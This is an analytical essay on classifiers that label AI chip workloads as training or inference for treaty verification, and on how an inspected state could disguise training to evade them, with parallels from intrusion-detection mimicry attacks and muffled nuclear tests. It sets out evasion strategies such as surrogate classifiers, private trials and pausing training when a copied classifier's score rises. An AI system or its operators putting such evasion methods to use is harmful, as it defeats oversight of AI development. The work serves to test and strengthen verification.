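# Testing AI workload classifiers against states that try to cheat

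## What workload classifiers do and why their accuracy on honest workloads is not enough

A workload classifier is a program that takes measurements from AI chips, or from the data centre around them, and labels what the chips are doing. The measurements may be power draw, memory use or network traffic. The usual labels are training a model, running an existing model (inference), and other computing, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Researchers have developed these programs with treaties in mind. If states agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, a classifier might let them check on each other without reading anyone's code or data.

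The verifier is the party that checks compliance, such as an inspectorate, a rival state or a joint body. The inspected state owns the data centres, controls the software that runs in them, and may be cheating. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of test workloads it labels correctly, which is not the same as its chance of catching a cheat. Two classifiers published in 2026 reach accuracies of 97% and 98%.

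### Training, inference and what a treaty might limit

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called weights. During inference, a chip passes an input, such as a question, through the weights layer by layer to compute an output. This forward pass leaves the weights unchanged. Training also begins with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with the right answer and runs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These quantities are called gradients. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights, and the cycle repeats on new data.

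The extra steps leave physical traces. The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and concluded that the weight update made training stand out most. They expect memory speed to limit the chip during the update, which would make the update electrically quieter than either pass.

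Training a large model also leaves a trace in power use. Thousands of chips each process their own share of the data, then pool their gradients before the next update, and they draw more power while computing than while communicating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put this cycle at about one second and note that data-centre and grid operators already treat the swings as an engineering problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, outsiders cannot observe the gradient traffic because it stays on the cluster's internal network. A verifier therefore needs an on-site sensor or readings from the chips.

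A treaty might restrict training but permit inference, because training creates more capable models while inference uses existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a treaty. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, smaller runs need neither, and current AI applications stay available. Under the draft, the first step in monitoring a chip is to determine whether it is running inference or training.

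An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives the economic reason to classify workloads instead of turning chips off. Chips without power can't train anything, but turning them off could also lose a great deal of value or interrupt critical services. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that the size of a training run is a rough proxy for danger and will probably become a worse one, because later fine-tuning and inference carry risks too.

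The draft treaty's limit applies to a total, but a classifier labels only what one chip did for a few seconds, so the verifier has to add up many labels to establish a violation. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre's operator shows that enough chip-hours went to permitted work to leave too few for a forbidden run. If the classifier mislabels a chip-hour of training as inference, that hour is counted as permitted work and the accounts appear to balance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) takes up the separate problem of how much computation, of any type, a power reading can establish.

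### From a signal to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a good worked example because its inputs are modest. Once a second, they logged nine of the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, called telemetry: how busy the processor and the memory were, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out.

The program cuts the record into stretches called windows and scores them one at a time. A 30-second window holds 30 readings of each of nine signals, or 270 numbers. The program uses these numbers to compute features, which are summary quantities chosen to separate one kind of work from another. The features include mean power, the variability of the power draw, the strength of any repeating rhythm, and the degree to which power and memory use rise and fall together.

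The features go to a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them. The trees learn these tests from a reference set of workloads whose true labels the researchers know. Together they estimate the probability that the window shows training, as a score between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a label. A window that scores 0.62 counts as training if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company, reluctant to accuse its customers, would choose a high one.

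Using other instruments mainly changes the first step. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the electrical current ten million times a second for five seconds and computed 30 features, mostly describing the signal's frequencies. Their forest classifier first separates AI from other computing, then separates training from inference.

A detector can also be built without any examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fitted a model only to recordings of the work the operator had declared, and flagged any window that departed from them. Kimpson calls this a signature check. To evade it, a cheat has to make training look like one particular declared job, which he argues is harder than making it look unlike training, as a cheat would to evade an ordinary classifier. This is plausible, but he did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector.

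### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy

Suppose a laboratory tests a classifier on 1,000 runs, half of them training and half permitted work. This hypothetical example assumes for simplicity that all training is forbidden.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Permitted work | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The detection rate is the share of violations that raise an alarm, here 490 out of 500, or 98%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads that raise one, here 10 out of 500, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all workloads labelled correctly, here 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so neither means much without the other. A program that labelled everything as training would have a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%. Rahman and Tajdari's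 headline accuracy of 98.2% comes with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

Whether a false-alarm rate is low enough also depends on what the researchers are counting. A 2% rate sounds small per run, but if the unit is a 30-second window, each compliant chip would produce about 58 false flags a day across 2,880 windows. Monitors therefore generally wait for a pattern of flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows.

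### Average accuracy and the worst case

The 500 training runs in the table could include 400 honest workloads, which nobody tried to disguise, and 100 runs that each used one of four evasion strategies, which are ways of altering a training run so that the classifier labels it as something permitted. If the classifier detected all 400 honest runs and all 90 runs that used the first three strategies, but none of the 10 that used the fourth, every number in the table would stay the same. Accuracy would still be 98%, but a state that used the fourth strategy would not raise an alarm.

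The trick is only arithmetic, and one can say exactly how far it goes. Accuracy is an average over the test set, in which each kind of workload weighs as much as its share of the runs. Let A be the accuracy and w the share of the test set that used a given strategy. Even if every one of the classifier's errors fell on that strategy, its detection rate could not be lower than

1 − (1 − A) / w.

If a classifier is 98% accurate on a test set and a cheating strategy makes up 10% of that set, the classifier must detect at least 80% of the workloads using that strategy, even if all its errors fall on them. If the strategy makes up 4%, the guaranteed detection rate drops to 50%. At 2% or below, 98% accuracy is compatible with any detection rate, including zero. A test set of only honest workloads contains no cheating strategies, so high accuracy on it does not guarantee that the classifier will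 detect any of them.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 workloads, of which 421 were disguised using 20 families of strategy. An average family had about 21 runs, or 1.5% of the total, while the classifier's error rate was 1.8%. Accuracy alone therefore could not rule out that the classifier had missed every run in an average family. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers scored windows of each run and some runs were longer than others. They present the 98.2% accuracy as a baseline without disguise, but it rests on 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it seems to include disguised runs. The researchers did not rely on accuracy alone and tested each family separately. Against disguises that were not in the classifier's training data, and whose designers had studied its internals, its detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

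An average is the right summary when future workloads will resemble the test set, as is roughly the case when a cloud company sorts its customers' ordinary jobs. An inspected state, however, chooses which workload the verifier will measure, and if it can find out which strategy works best, it has no reason to use any other. The right measure for a treaty is therefore the lowest detection rate across all the strategies the state has the resources to use.

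Disguising training slows it down, and a state may not accept the delay. The evasion penalty is the share of training throughput that a strategy gives up. Suppose the fourth strategy in the invented test gives up 40%. A run that would have taken 60 days now takes 100, which a determined government might well accept. If the strategy gave up 95%, the same run would take more than three years, and the verifier could reasonably exclude it. The worst-case detection rate would then rise from 0% to 100%, the rate for the other three strategies, with no change to the classifier. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could accept a 20% slowdown to make training look like inference. The four strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced throughput by between 28% and 69%. The largest penalty a state would accept depends on how many chips it has and how much of a hurry it is in, and a laboratory can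 measure neither.

A large training run lasts weeks, so a state that evades the classifier in one window must keep evading it to hide the run. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, yet the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. But if the altered schedule puts every window on the wrong side of the threshold, watching for longer doesn't help.

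A second difficulty, harder to get around, is that a test can include only the strategies someone has thought of. Sampling error aside, the lowest detection rate in any published test is therefore an upper limit on the true worst case, which may be lower. Rahman and Tajdari hope that physics sets a lower limit on the detection rate, because training must use three times the energy of inference for the same amount of text, however the operator rearranges it. The premise seems right, but the verifier does not know how much text the chips have processed. A chip that trains on one page and a chip that answers questions on three may use the same energy. The constraint does guarantee that some disguises reduce throughput, so whether a state can use them depends on how much lost throughput it can tolerate.

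### Classifiers in proposals for treaties

The people who proposed classifiers for this purpose mostly anticipated that states might try to fool them. Scher and Thiergart list power draw, bandwidth and processor utilisation as measures that a verifier could use to tell training from inference, but in the same passage they call many such methods "easily spoofable" by a state. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running a permitted job and record its power signature. Afterwards, the inspector would check only that the readings stay close to that signature. They have more confidence in limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would still allow text inference but make sharing gradients impractical.

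In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give classifiers a smaller role. They describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. One layer uses analogue sensors such as power meters, mainly to check that the computing a state has declared adds up to the total it could have done. They say the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances a good deal, and they ask for red teaming, in which testers try to cheat the system.

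*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips that can report how much computing a job used, and how many chips took part, in a form that outsiders can trust. Telemetry classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's depend on hardware of this sort, because an operator who can forge the readings has no need to disguise the work.

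Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, defined a verification method as one that has to work against a party actively hiding a violation. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed workload classification and robustness to "adversarial gaming" as unsolved problems, and described customers who add noise to their use of the chips or split a job across several accounts, providers or clusters. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against evasion to find out which has the advantage.

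## How disguise defeated earlier detectors

In the 1980s, computer-security researchers began building programs that learn permitted behaviour and flag departures from it. By 2002, others had shown that an intruder could imitate permitted behaviour and still do damage. Nuclear-test negotiators faced a similar problem in 1959, when a physicist worked out how a state might muffle an explosion that both sides had expected to detect.

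### Learning what normal looks like

An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when someone attacks a computer. Some systems look for patterns from known attacks, and an intruder can evade them by varying the attack slightly. Anomaly detectors instead record how a computer behaves in normal use and flag anything unfamiliar, so in principle they can catch new attacks.

Many later detectors followed the design that Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues published in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). The researchers recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. They slid a short window along the record and stored in a database which calls followed which, and at what distance. To check a new record, they slid the same window along it and counted the pairs of calls missing from the database. In their worked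 example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

The researchers tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. A set of 112 artificial messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, yet with a window of six calls the database needed only about 1,500 entries. Attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Normal mail had essentially no mismatches, partly because the researchers kept adding mismatches from normal mail to the database until they stopped appearing. They set no alarm threshold and so reported no false-alarm rate. The method also depends on clean examples of normal behaviour, which an attacker could corrupt in what is known as a poisoning attack.

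Forrest and colleagues expected to miss some intrusions, such as a person logging in with a stolen account, because these produce normal sequences. That left open whether an intruder could disguise an attack that the detector would otherwise catch.

### The mimicry attack

Wagner and Soto (2002) took up this case in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works, since the code of any popular product will leak, and that he can guess most of its database, since the same software behaves much the same way on similar machines. They also assumed that he can take control of a program without making a system call, which is often true.

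They then defined two sets of call sequences. Let A be all the sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M all the sequences that achieve the intruder's aim. An undetectable attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

An intruder wants to make M, the set of system-call sequences that carry out the attack, as large as possible. The simplest way is to pad the attack with extra calls. Nearly every system call is harmless if the program makes it with an invalid argument, so that it fails. The detectors of the time recorded the call and ignored the failure, so an intruder could insert almost any call anywhere to make a sequence look familiar. He can also reorder steps or swap one call for another with the same effect. Wagner and Soto described M and the set of sequences the detector accepts as finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states and allowed next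 steps. They then used a standard algorithm to search for a sequence in both sets, which took less than a second.

Wagner and Soto targeted pH, a descendant of Forrest's detector, guarding a file-transfer server. They trained it on two days of large downloads and confirmed that it caught a published attack script. Their search for a disguised version found nothing at first, because three of the calls in the script could not occur without a mismatch. They therefore replaced the interactive command prompt that the script opened for the intruder with a hidden administrator account, which did similar harm without the three calls. The search then found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight did the damage and the rest were padding. The sequence produced no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught it. Once the software existed, the work took a few hours.

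Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the database offline, but never built the attack or ran it on a protected machine. They tested one script, one server program and one detector, and said that this showed a risk existed but did not measure its size. They recommended that designers record which calls fail and what arguments calls carry, and keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. They also asked that every proposal for a new detector include an analysis of how to evade it.

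In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They looked for a detector's blind spots and then altered common attacks to fit them. Short windows create one such blind spot, because a detector that scores six calls at a time will accept an entirely new sequence of ten calls if every run of six within it is familiar. Workload classifiers also score short windows, so they could accept a training run if each 30-second window resembles permitted work, even if the full day does not.

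### Richer signals and larger models

Attackers can evade even a detector that has a detailed model of normal behaviour. PAYL, a detector for network traffic, recorded how often each of the 256 possible byte values appeared in normal packets. It caught every attack produced by CLET, a public tool that pads attacks to resemble normal traffic. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, then designed a disguise for PAYL itself. They re-encoded the attack using bytes common in normal traffic and added padding until its byte frequencies matched those of normal packets.

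Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic, over four million packets, but an attacker who watched similar traffic needed only 8 to 14 packets of the chosen length to build a good enough copy of PAYL's profile. Against a version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes, the attacker needed 18 to 40 packets.

Stricter thresholds also helped only a little. When the operator accepted false alarms on one normal packet in 10,000, a disguised attack got through in a single packet of the largest size tested. Accepting false alarms on one packet in ten, which few networks could tolerate, only forced the attacker to spread the attack over three packets. Counting pairs was only slightly better in practice, because pair counts varied so much in normal traffic that the threshold had to be loose.

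Later detectors used far more context by examining provenance graphs, which record a computer's history as a network of programs, files and connections, with a link for each event. Several research groups trained machine-learning models to recognise abnormal graphs. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, tested five of these detectors with more than 100 recorded attacks and evaded all of them every time. They left the attacks unchanged and surrounded them with activity copied from legitimate programs. This works because a graph is too large to compare whole, so each detector summarises it, and enough normal activity can dominate the summary. They also evaded several detectors working together.

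The same researchers tried a general-purpose program that searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. After seven days it had not evaded even StreamSpot, which they considered relatively simple. If they had stopped there, StreamSpot would have seemed robust.

*MirGuard* (2025) responds to these attacks by proposing a provenance detector meant to withstand manipulated graphs. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban observe that the earlier evasions largely overlooked newer detectors, which judge each program or file in its full context, and that disguises relying only on how often events occur work less well against them. The complete evasion that Goyal and colleagues achieved may therefore not extend to all such systems, but it shows that five published designs had passed their developers' tests with a weakness that a determined attacker could find.

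### Malware and the processor's own counters

The closest technical parallel to a workload classifier is a malware detector that reads hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as memory accesses and wrongly predicted branches. Like GPU telemetry, these counts show how a chip is working without revealing the data it is processing. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (2013), Demme, Maycock and colleagues trained classifiers on these counts for Android and Linux programs. After training on a few variants of a malware family, the classifiers could recognise many others. The researchers hoped to run such a detector in hardware, out of reach of software that an intruder might control.

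An author trying to evade a detector is a much harder test than minor variations between versions of a virus. In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues reconstructed existing detectors by observing their outputs, then modified malware to evade the copies without slowing it substantially. Simple detectors still failed after being retrained on the modified malware. More complex ones learned to catch it, but the researchers could reconstruct and evade the retrained versions too.

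Their own design switches at random among several different detectors, so an attacker cannot predict which one will score a stretch of activity. In their tests it resisted both reconstruction and evasion, and it did so more strongly when it used more detectors and more varied ones. Fogla and colleagues had suggested a similar use of secret random choices against blending. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the designers' own attacks. Goyal and colleagues also succeeded against a combination of detectors, which suggests that adding detectors is not enough if one disguise works on them all.

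Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, examined 41 security papers that relied on counters. Counts can differ between identical runs, and careless monitoring software can mix one program's events into another's count when the processor switches between them. They showed that such errors could undermine malware detection, and that an attacker could manipulate the counters to get past some defences. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, argued that whether a program is malicious depends on its purpose, which low-level counts need not reflect. When they hid ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++, their detectors missed it.

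This last objection is weaker against workload classifiers. Ransomware and backup software both encrypt files, but training and inference use different arithmetic.

### Muffled nuclear tests

States faced the same problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to study how to verify such a ban. They judged that about 170 land stations and ten ships would be adequate for underground explosions down to about five kilotons, with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful events.

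In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, showed that a state might defeat the seismic part of the network. A bomb that explodes in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If it explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter and his colleagues predicted that this decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. In theory, a 1,500-kiloton explosion could look like a five-kiloton one if a state could dig a large enough cavity.

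The United States did not test the theory with a nuclear explosion until December 1966. In the Sterling test, it set off a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt. The theory was right in principle but overstated the effect roughly fourfold. A factor of 70 would still have been a serious problem for the Geneva network. By then, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had left underground testing legal, after the two sides failed to agree on inspections. Decoupling had been one of the American arguments for stricter inspections.

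Preparing the disguise created its own problems. Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton explosion in solid salt two years before Sterling, created the Sterling cavity and was large enough for distant seismographs to record. A cheat could excavate a cavity by other means, but at a given depth the volume needed grows in proportion to the size of the explosion, and the cheat would have to dispose of the rock or brine.

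### Where the comparison with AI training holds

Wagner and Soto's two sets apply to workload classifiers with little change. A is now the set of signals that the classifier labels as permitted, and M is the set of signals a training run can give off while still producing the model the state wants. The state can hide a training run from the classifier if even one signal is in both sets. A is large because a classifier for ordinary data centres has to accept inference on models of every size, scientific simulation and much else. Kimpson's signature check compares the signal with one declared job, which follows Wagner and Soto's advice to keep the database of normal behaviour small.

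A treaty can also shrink A by changing what is permitted. A network administrator can rarely do this, since a mail server, for example, has to be allowed to send mail. Two states could agree that chips reserved for inference will run only a few approved programs or will have slow connections between them, which would remove much of the permitted activity that a training run could imitate.

The comparison is weakest on the burden of disguise. Wagner and Soto's intruder needed eight useful calls, and the other 127 added almost nothing to his work. Training requires an enormous amount of useful work. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 12 days on 1,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the state padded the run in the intruder's proportions, and each padding operation took as long as a useful one, the evasion penalty would be 94%. The run would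 take about 195 days, or need 17 times as many chips to finish in 12 days. The state would also have to hide its training for the whole run, whereas an intruder only has to escape notice for a moment.

Disguising training can add much less overhead than that, as Gargiulo and Kulp's strategies did, but it still adds some. In this respect disguised training is more like decoupling than hacking. Seismologists could estimate the largest explosion that a cavity of a given size would hide. Similarly, a verifier who knows how many chips a state has and how much overhead the most efficient disguise that works would add could estimate the largest training run the state could conceal in a given number of months. The estimate would be only as good as the verifier's knowledge of the most efficient disguise.

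## What the inspected state knows and can test in private

The inspected state is better placed than the verifier to find the most efficient disguise, because it can test disguises in private. How much this helps depends on what it knows about the detector. Researchers who study attacks on learned classifiers grade attackers by this knowledge, from black-box attackers, who cannot see the classifier's internals, to white-box attackers, who know them completely. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides the knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the classifier computes, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters.

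### Six levels of knowledge

At the lowest level of knowledge, the state knows only which signals the verifier measures. It can clamp a commercial current probe like Kimpson's around the cables of its own chips, record a disguised training run and an ordinary inference job, and try to reduce the differences it finds, but it has to guess which ones matter to the classifier. Attackers rarely know less than this. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that even attacks that supposedly need no knowledge usually rely on some idea of the features.

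A state that also knows which types of feature a classifier uses can avoid disguises that are unlikely to work. Gargiulo and Kulp chose features that do not depend on the absolute strength of the signal, and Rahman and Tajdari removed absolute levels of power and memory from the step that separates training from inference. Matching the wattage of an inference job would therefore gain the state little in either case.

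If the state knows the features and the type of classifier, it can build a similar one, called a surrogate. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes how an attacker can train a surrogate on examples it collects itself, then design attacks against the surrogate in the hope that they also work on the real target. Much of the material for a surrogate workload classifier is public. Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and the code for their workloads.

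A surrogate can be a poor copy, though. Kimpson built one to Gargiulo and Kulp's published design and tested it on a run that hid training beside inference. The surrogate flagged 0.6% of the windows, while a classifier fitted to his main recordings flagged all of them. He also tested two classifiers Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One missed the run entirely. The other, which had also been fitted to examples of disguised training, caught it, but labelled every window of prompt reading, a normal part of inference, as training. A state that had tuned its disguise against the first classifier would have set off an alarm from the second.

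At the fourth level, the state can submit workloads to the real classifier and learn whether each one raises an alarm. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) builds attacks from this accept-or-reject feedback alone. The state can also use these results as labels to train a more faithful surrogate.

A state that can see the classifier's scores learns more than one that sees only its labels. A change that lowers a workload's score from 0.8 to 0.6 may still leave it above the threshold, but the state now knows that the change helped. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) therefore treats attackers who see scores separately from those who see only the final output. Rahman and Tajdari classed one of their strongest strategies as white-box, but it would have needed only scores, because it ran a copy of the classifier alongside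 the workload and paused training whenever the score rose too high.

With full internals, the state can read the decision trees and the threshold and work out which signals count as permitted, instead of inferring this from the classifier's answers. It still does not control the noise in the measurements. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues gave the operator the detector, its settings, its threshold and the meter's specification, but not the random noise in the meter's readings.

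### Why a state that hosts the classifier sits near the top

A state that hosts a workload classifier has the same models of chip as those under inspection and may have the detector itself on site, whereas a spammer can only probe an email filter through someone else's server. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) treats white-box attacks as feasible when a classifier runs on the user's own machine, since the attacker can take it apart. The same applies to a monitoring program on the state's own servers, unless something stops the state's engineers from reading it.

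A state that doesn't have the program can still rebuild it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that attackers can gain white-box knowledge by first reverse-engineering the model. Kimpson's signature check makes this easier in one respect, because its reference recordings are of declared jobs, which the state can run again at any time and record with its own probe. Kimpson's detector flagged only 0.6% of the text generation he recorded again on another day, so the state could probably make a fairly close copy if it spread its recordings over several days.

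A state could also steal the classifier. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying how states use AI chips, assumes that both sides have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

### A hundred private trials

Suppose a classifier catches a disguised training run with probability 0.98. The state tries 100 different disguises on its own chips against its own copy of the classifier. If the trials are independent, the chance that the classifier catches all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

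1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If the state privately tests 100 disguises against a classifier that catches 98% of disguised training, two pass on average. The state uses one of those two for the real run and discards the rest. The verifier still believes the classifier catches 98% of disguised training, but never sees the disguises that failed in private. Thirty-five trials would give the state an even chance of finding a disguise that passes, and 228 would give it a 99% chance. To keep the state's chance below 5% over 100 trials, the classifier would have to catch each disguise with probability 99.95%.

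A state that tests offline can fail without alerting anyone. If it had to experiment on the live monitor, its first attempt would pass only 2% of the time, and it would set off an average of 49 alarms before an attempt succeeded. Offline trials also take little computing. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or five minutes of chip time each. A cluster of 10,000 chips does 117 GPU-hours of computing in 42 seconds.

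The 87% figure assumes that the disguises succeed or fail independently. If they are 100 small variations on one idea, the classifier may catch them all for the same reason, for instance because every one leaves the optimiser's update visible. If they all succeed or fail together, the state's chance drops to 2%. Trying disguises from different families reduces this problem. The calculation also leaves out the state's ability to learn from each failure, which would raise its chance.

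The calculation also assumes that a disguise that passes once will pass again, but noise can break this assumption. If every disguise has a 2% chance of passing on any given run, the one that passed was lucky, and the verifier will catch it 98% of the time in real use. If instead 2% of disguises always pass, the state has found one that will keep working. The state can tell the two cases apart by repeating the trial, because a disguise with a 2% chance per run would pass three more runs only about eight times in a million.

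Differences between the trial and the real run protect the verifier better than noise that is the same in both. Kimpson fitted a reference to about four minutes of one day's text generation. It flagged 11% of the rest of that run, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, classifiers built on a single consumer graphics card were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, although accuracy stayed above 90% when classifiers were moved from one data-centre chip to another. A state that tuned its disguise on the wrong chips, or on a single afternoon, could be caught.

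But the state can avoid most of these differences by running its trials on the same chips, in the same building, over many days. It can also choose a disguise that passes by a wide margin. A threshold it has not been shown is harder to reproduce. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, but it moved between 0.545 and 0.641 when he resampled the runs that set it. A state that did not know the verifier's value would have to keep its score below 0.545 to be safe. The best-hidden run in his recordings never scored below 0.658, although he did not tune any of the runs to evade the detector.

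Rehearsal also becomes harder with scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in their experiments, and a disguise that works on eight may fail on thousands of chips over several weeks. The state could rehearse with more chips, but each trial would cost far more.

Some verification schemes are designed to make every attempt at cheating require a lot of computation. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), a paper on proving that a training run was honest, the verifier issues a fresh random number for each attempt, accepts one attempt per number, and rejects any run that the trainer abandons. With a check rate of 1%, a cheating trainer would need about 100 full training runs on average to get one through. A state trying to fool a workload classifier faces no such rules, because it can run private trials without registering them with anyone.

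### Disaster scenario or baseline?

In the last of their five rounds of testing, Rahman and Tajdari gave evaders the classifier's internals, and detection rates were as low as 43%. They called this round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compared it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. On this view, a careful regulator should seldom face an evader with white-box access.

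This seems too optimistic for a treaty between rivals. A government is unlikely to let its rival install a device in its data centres that could be used to accuse it of cheating unless its own engineers have examined the device. They would want to know that it collects only the agreed signals and does not flag permitted work. The state would then receive the classifier as a condition of the agreement, without stealing it, so white-box access would be the baseline.

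The disagreement depends largely on who is evading. Rahman and Tajdari consider two evaders, a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and an operator who owns them. Their description fits the cloud customer, who would have to steal the company's classifier, but it fits an inspected state badly. They do take white-box attacks seriously, and ask for more rounds of them to find out whether resistance improves or whether an evader with full access can always win, and how much throughput evasion would sacrifice. But if white-box access is the baseline, treaty negotiators should judge a classifier mainly by its results in such tests and treat its accuracy against less informed evaders as secondary.

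Mutual distrust may not require both states to inspect the classifier. The inspected state could examine only the sensor and the data leaving the building, while the verifier scored the data on its own machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that moves in this direction. It separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation and relies on small components that each side trusts for itself. If the verifier ran a classifier this way, however, the accused state could not check how the verifier had reached its verdict, and the verifier would have to keep the classifier secret from the other side's hackers.

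### What the verifier can still keep secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They say that researchers should assume the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, except for a small secret that the defender can easily replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system.

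A workload classifier's parameters make a poor secret. The verifier could retrain the classifier after a leak, but a new one built from the same recordings would probably share many of the old one's blind spots. An attacker who can query the classifier can also approximate it. A random measurement schedule is a better secret because the verifier can draw new numbers for every audit, and an attacker can't predict future numbers from past ones. This suggests publishing the sensor, the features and the classifier, and keeping secret only when the verifier will measure and which recordings it will score.

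Related designs already make similar divisions. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider trained a model as agreed, the provider knows the rules but must commit to its evidence before it learns what the auditor will sample. MIRI's design also draws random samples from records that are already fixed.

Keeping the schedule of scored windows secret helps only if the state's disguise sometimes fails. Suppose a disguise fails in 5% of windows and the verifier scores 60 windows at random. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, if the failures are independent. A state that knew the schedule could run only permitted work in those 60 windows and train the rest of the time. Random window lengths and starting points would also weaken one of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box strategies, which relied on knowing where the windows began and ended.

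Keeping the only copy of the classifier on the verifier's machines would deny the state direct access to its scores and parameters. The state would have to rely on a surrogate, which Kimpson's results suggest could be an unreliable guide. But a classifier built on the verifier's chips must also work on the state's chips, and the differences that make a surrogate unreliable could mislead the verifier too.

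Query limits protect a classifier less under a treaty than in a commercial service. A company can make an attack expensive by charging for each query, though tight limits would also restrict ordinary customers. A treaty verifier can withhold scores and delay reporting alarms, but a state that runs a small disguised job and hears nothing for months still learns that the disguise may have worked. If the state has built its own copy of the classifier, it can query that copy without limit.

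Sealed hardware would stop the state from reading the classifier's parameters out of a monitor on its premises, and could also keep it from forging telemetry. Even with both protections, the state could still run private trials against a surrogate classifier.

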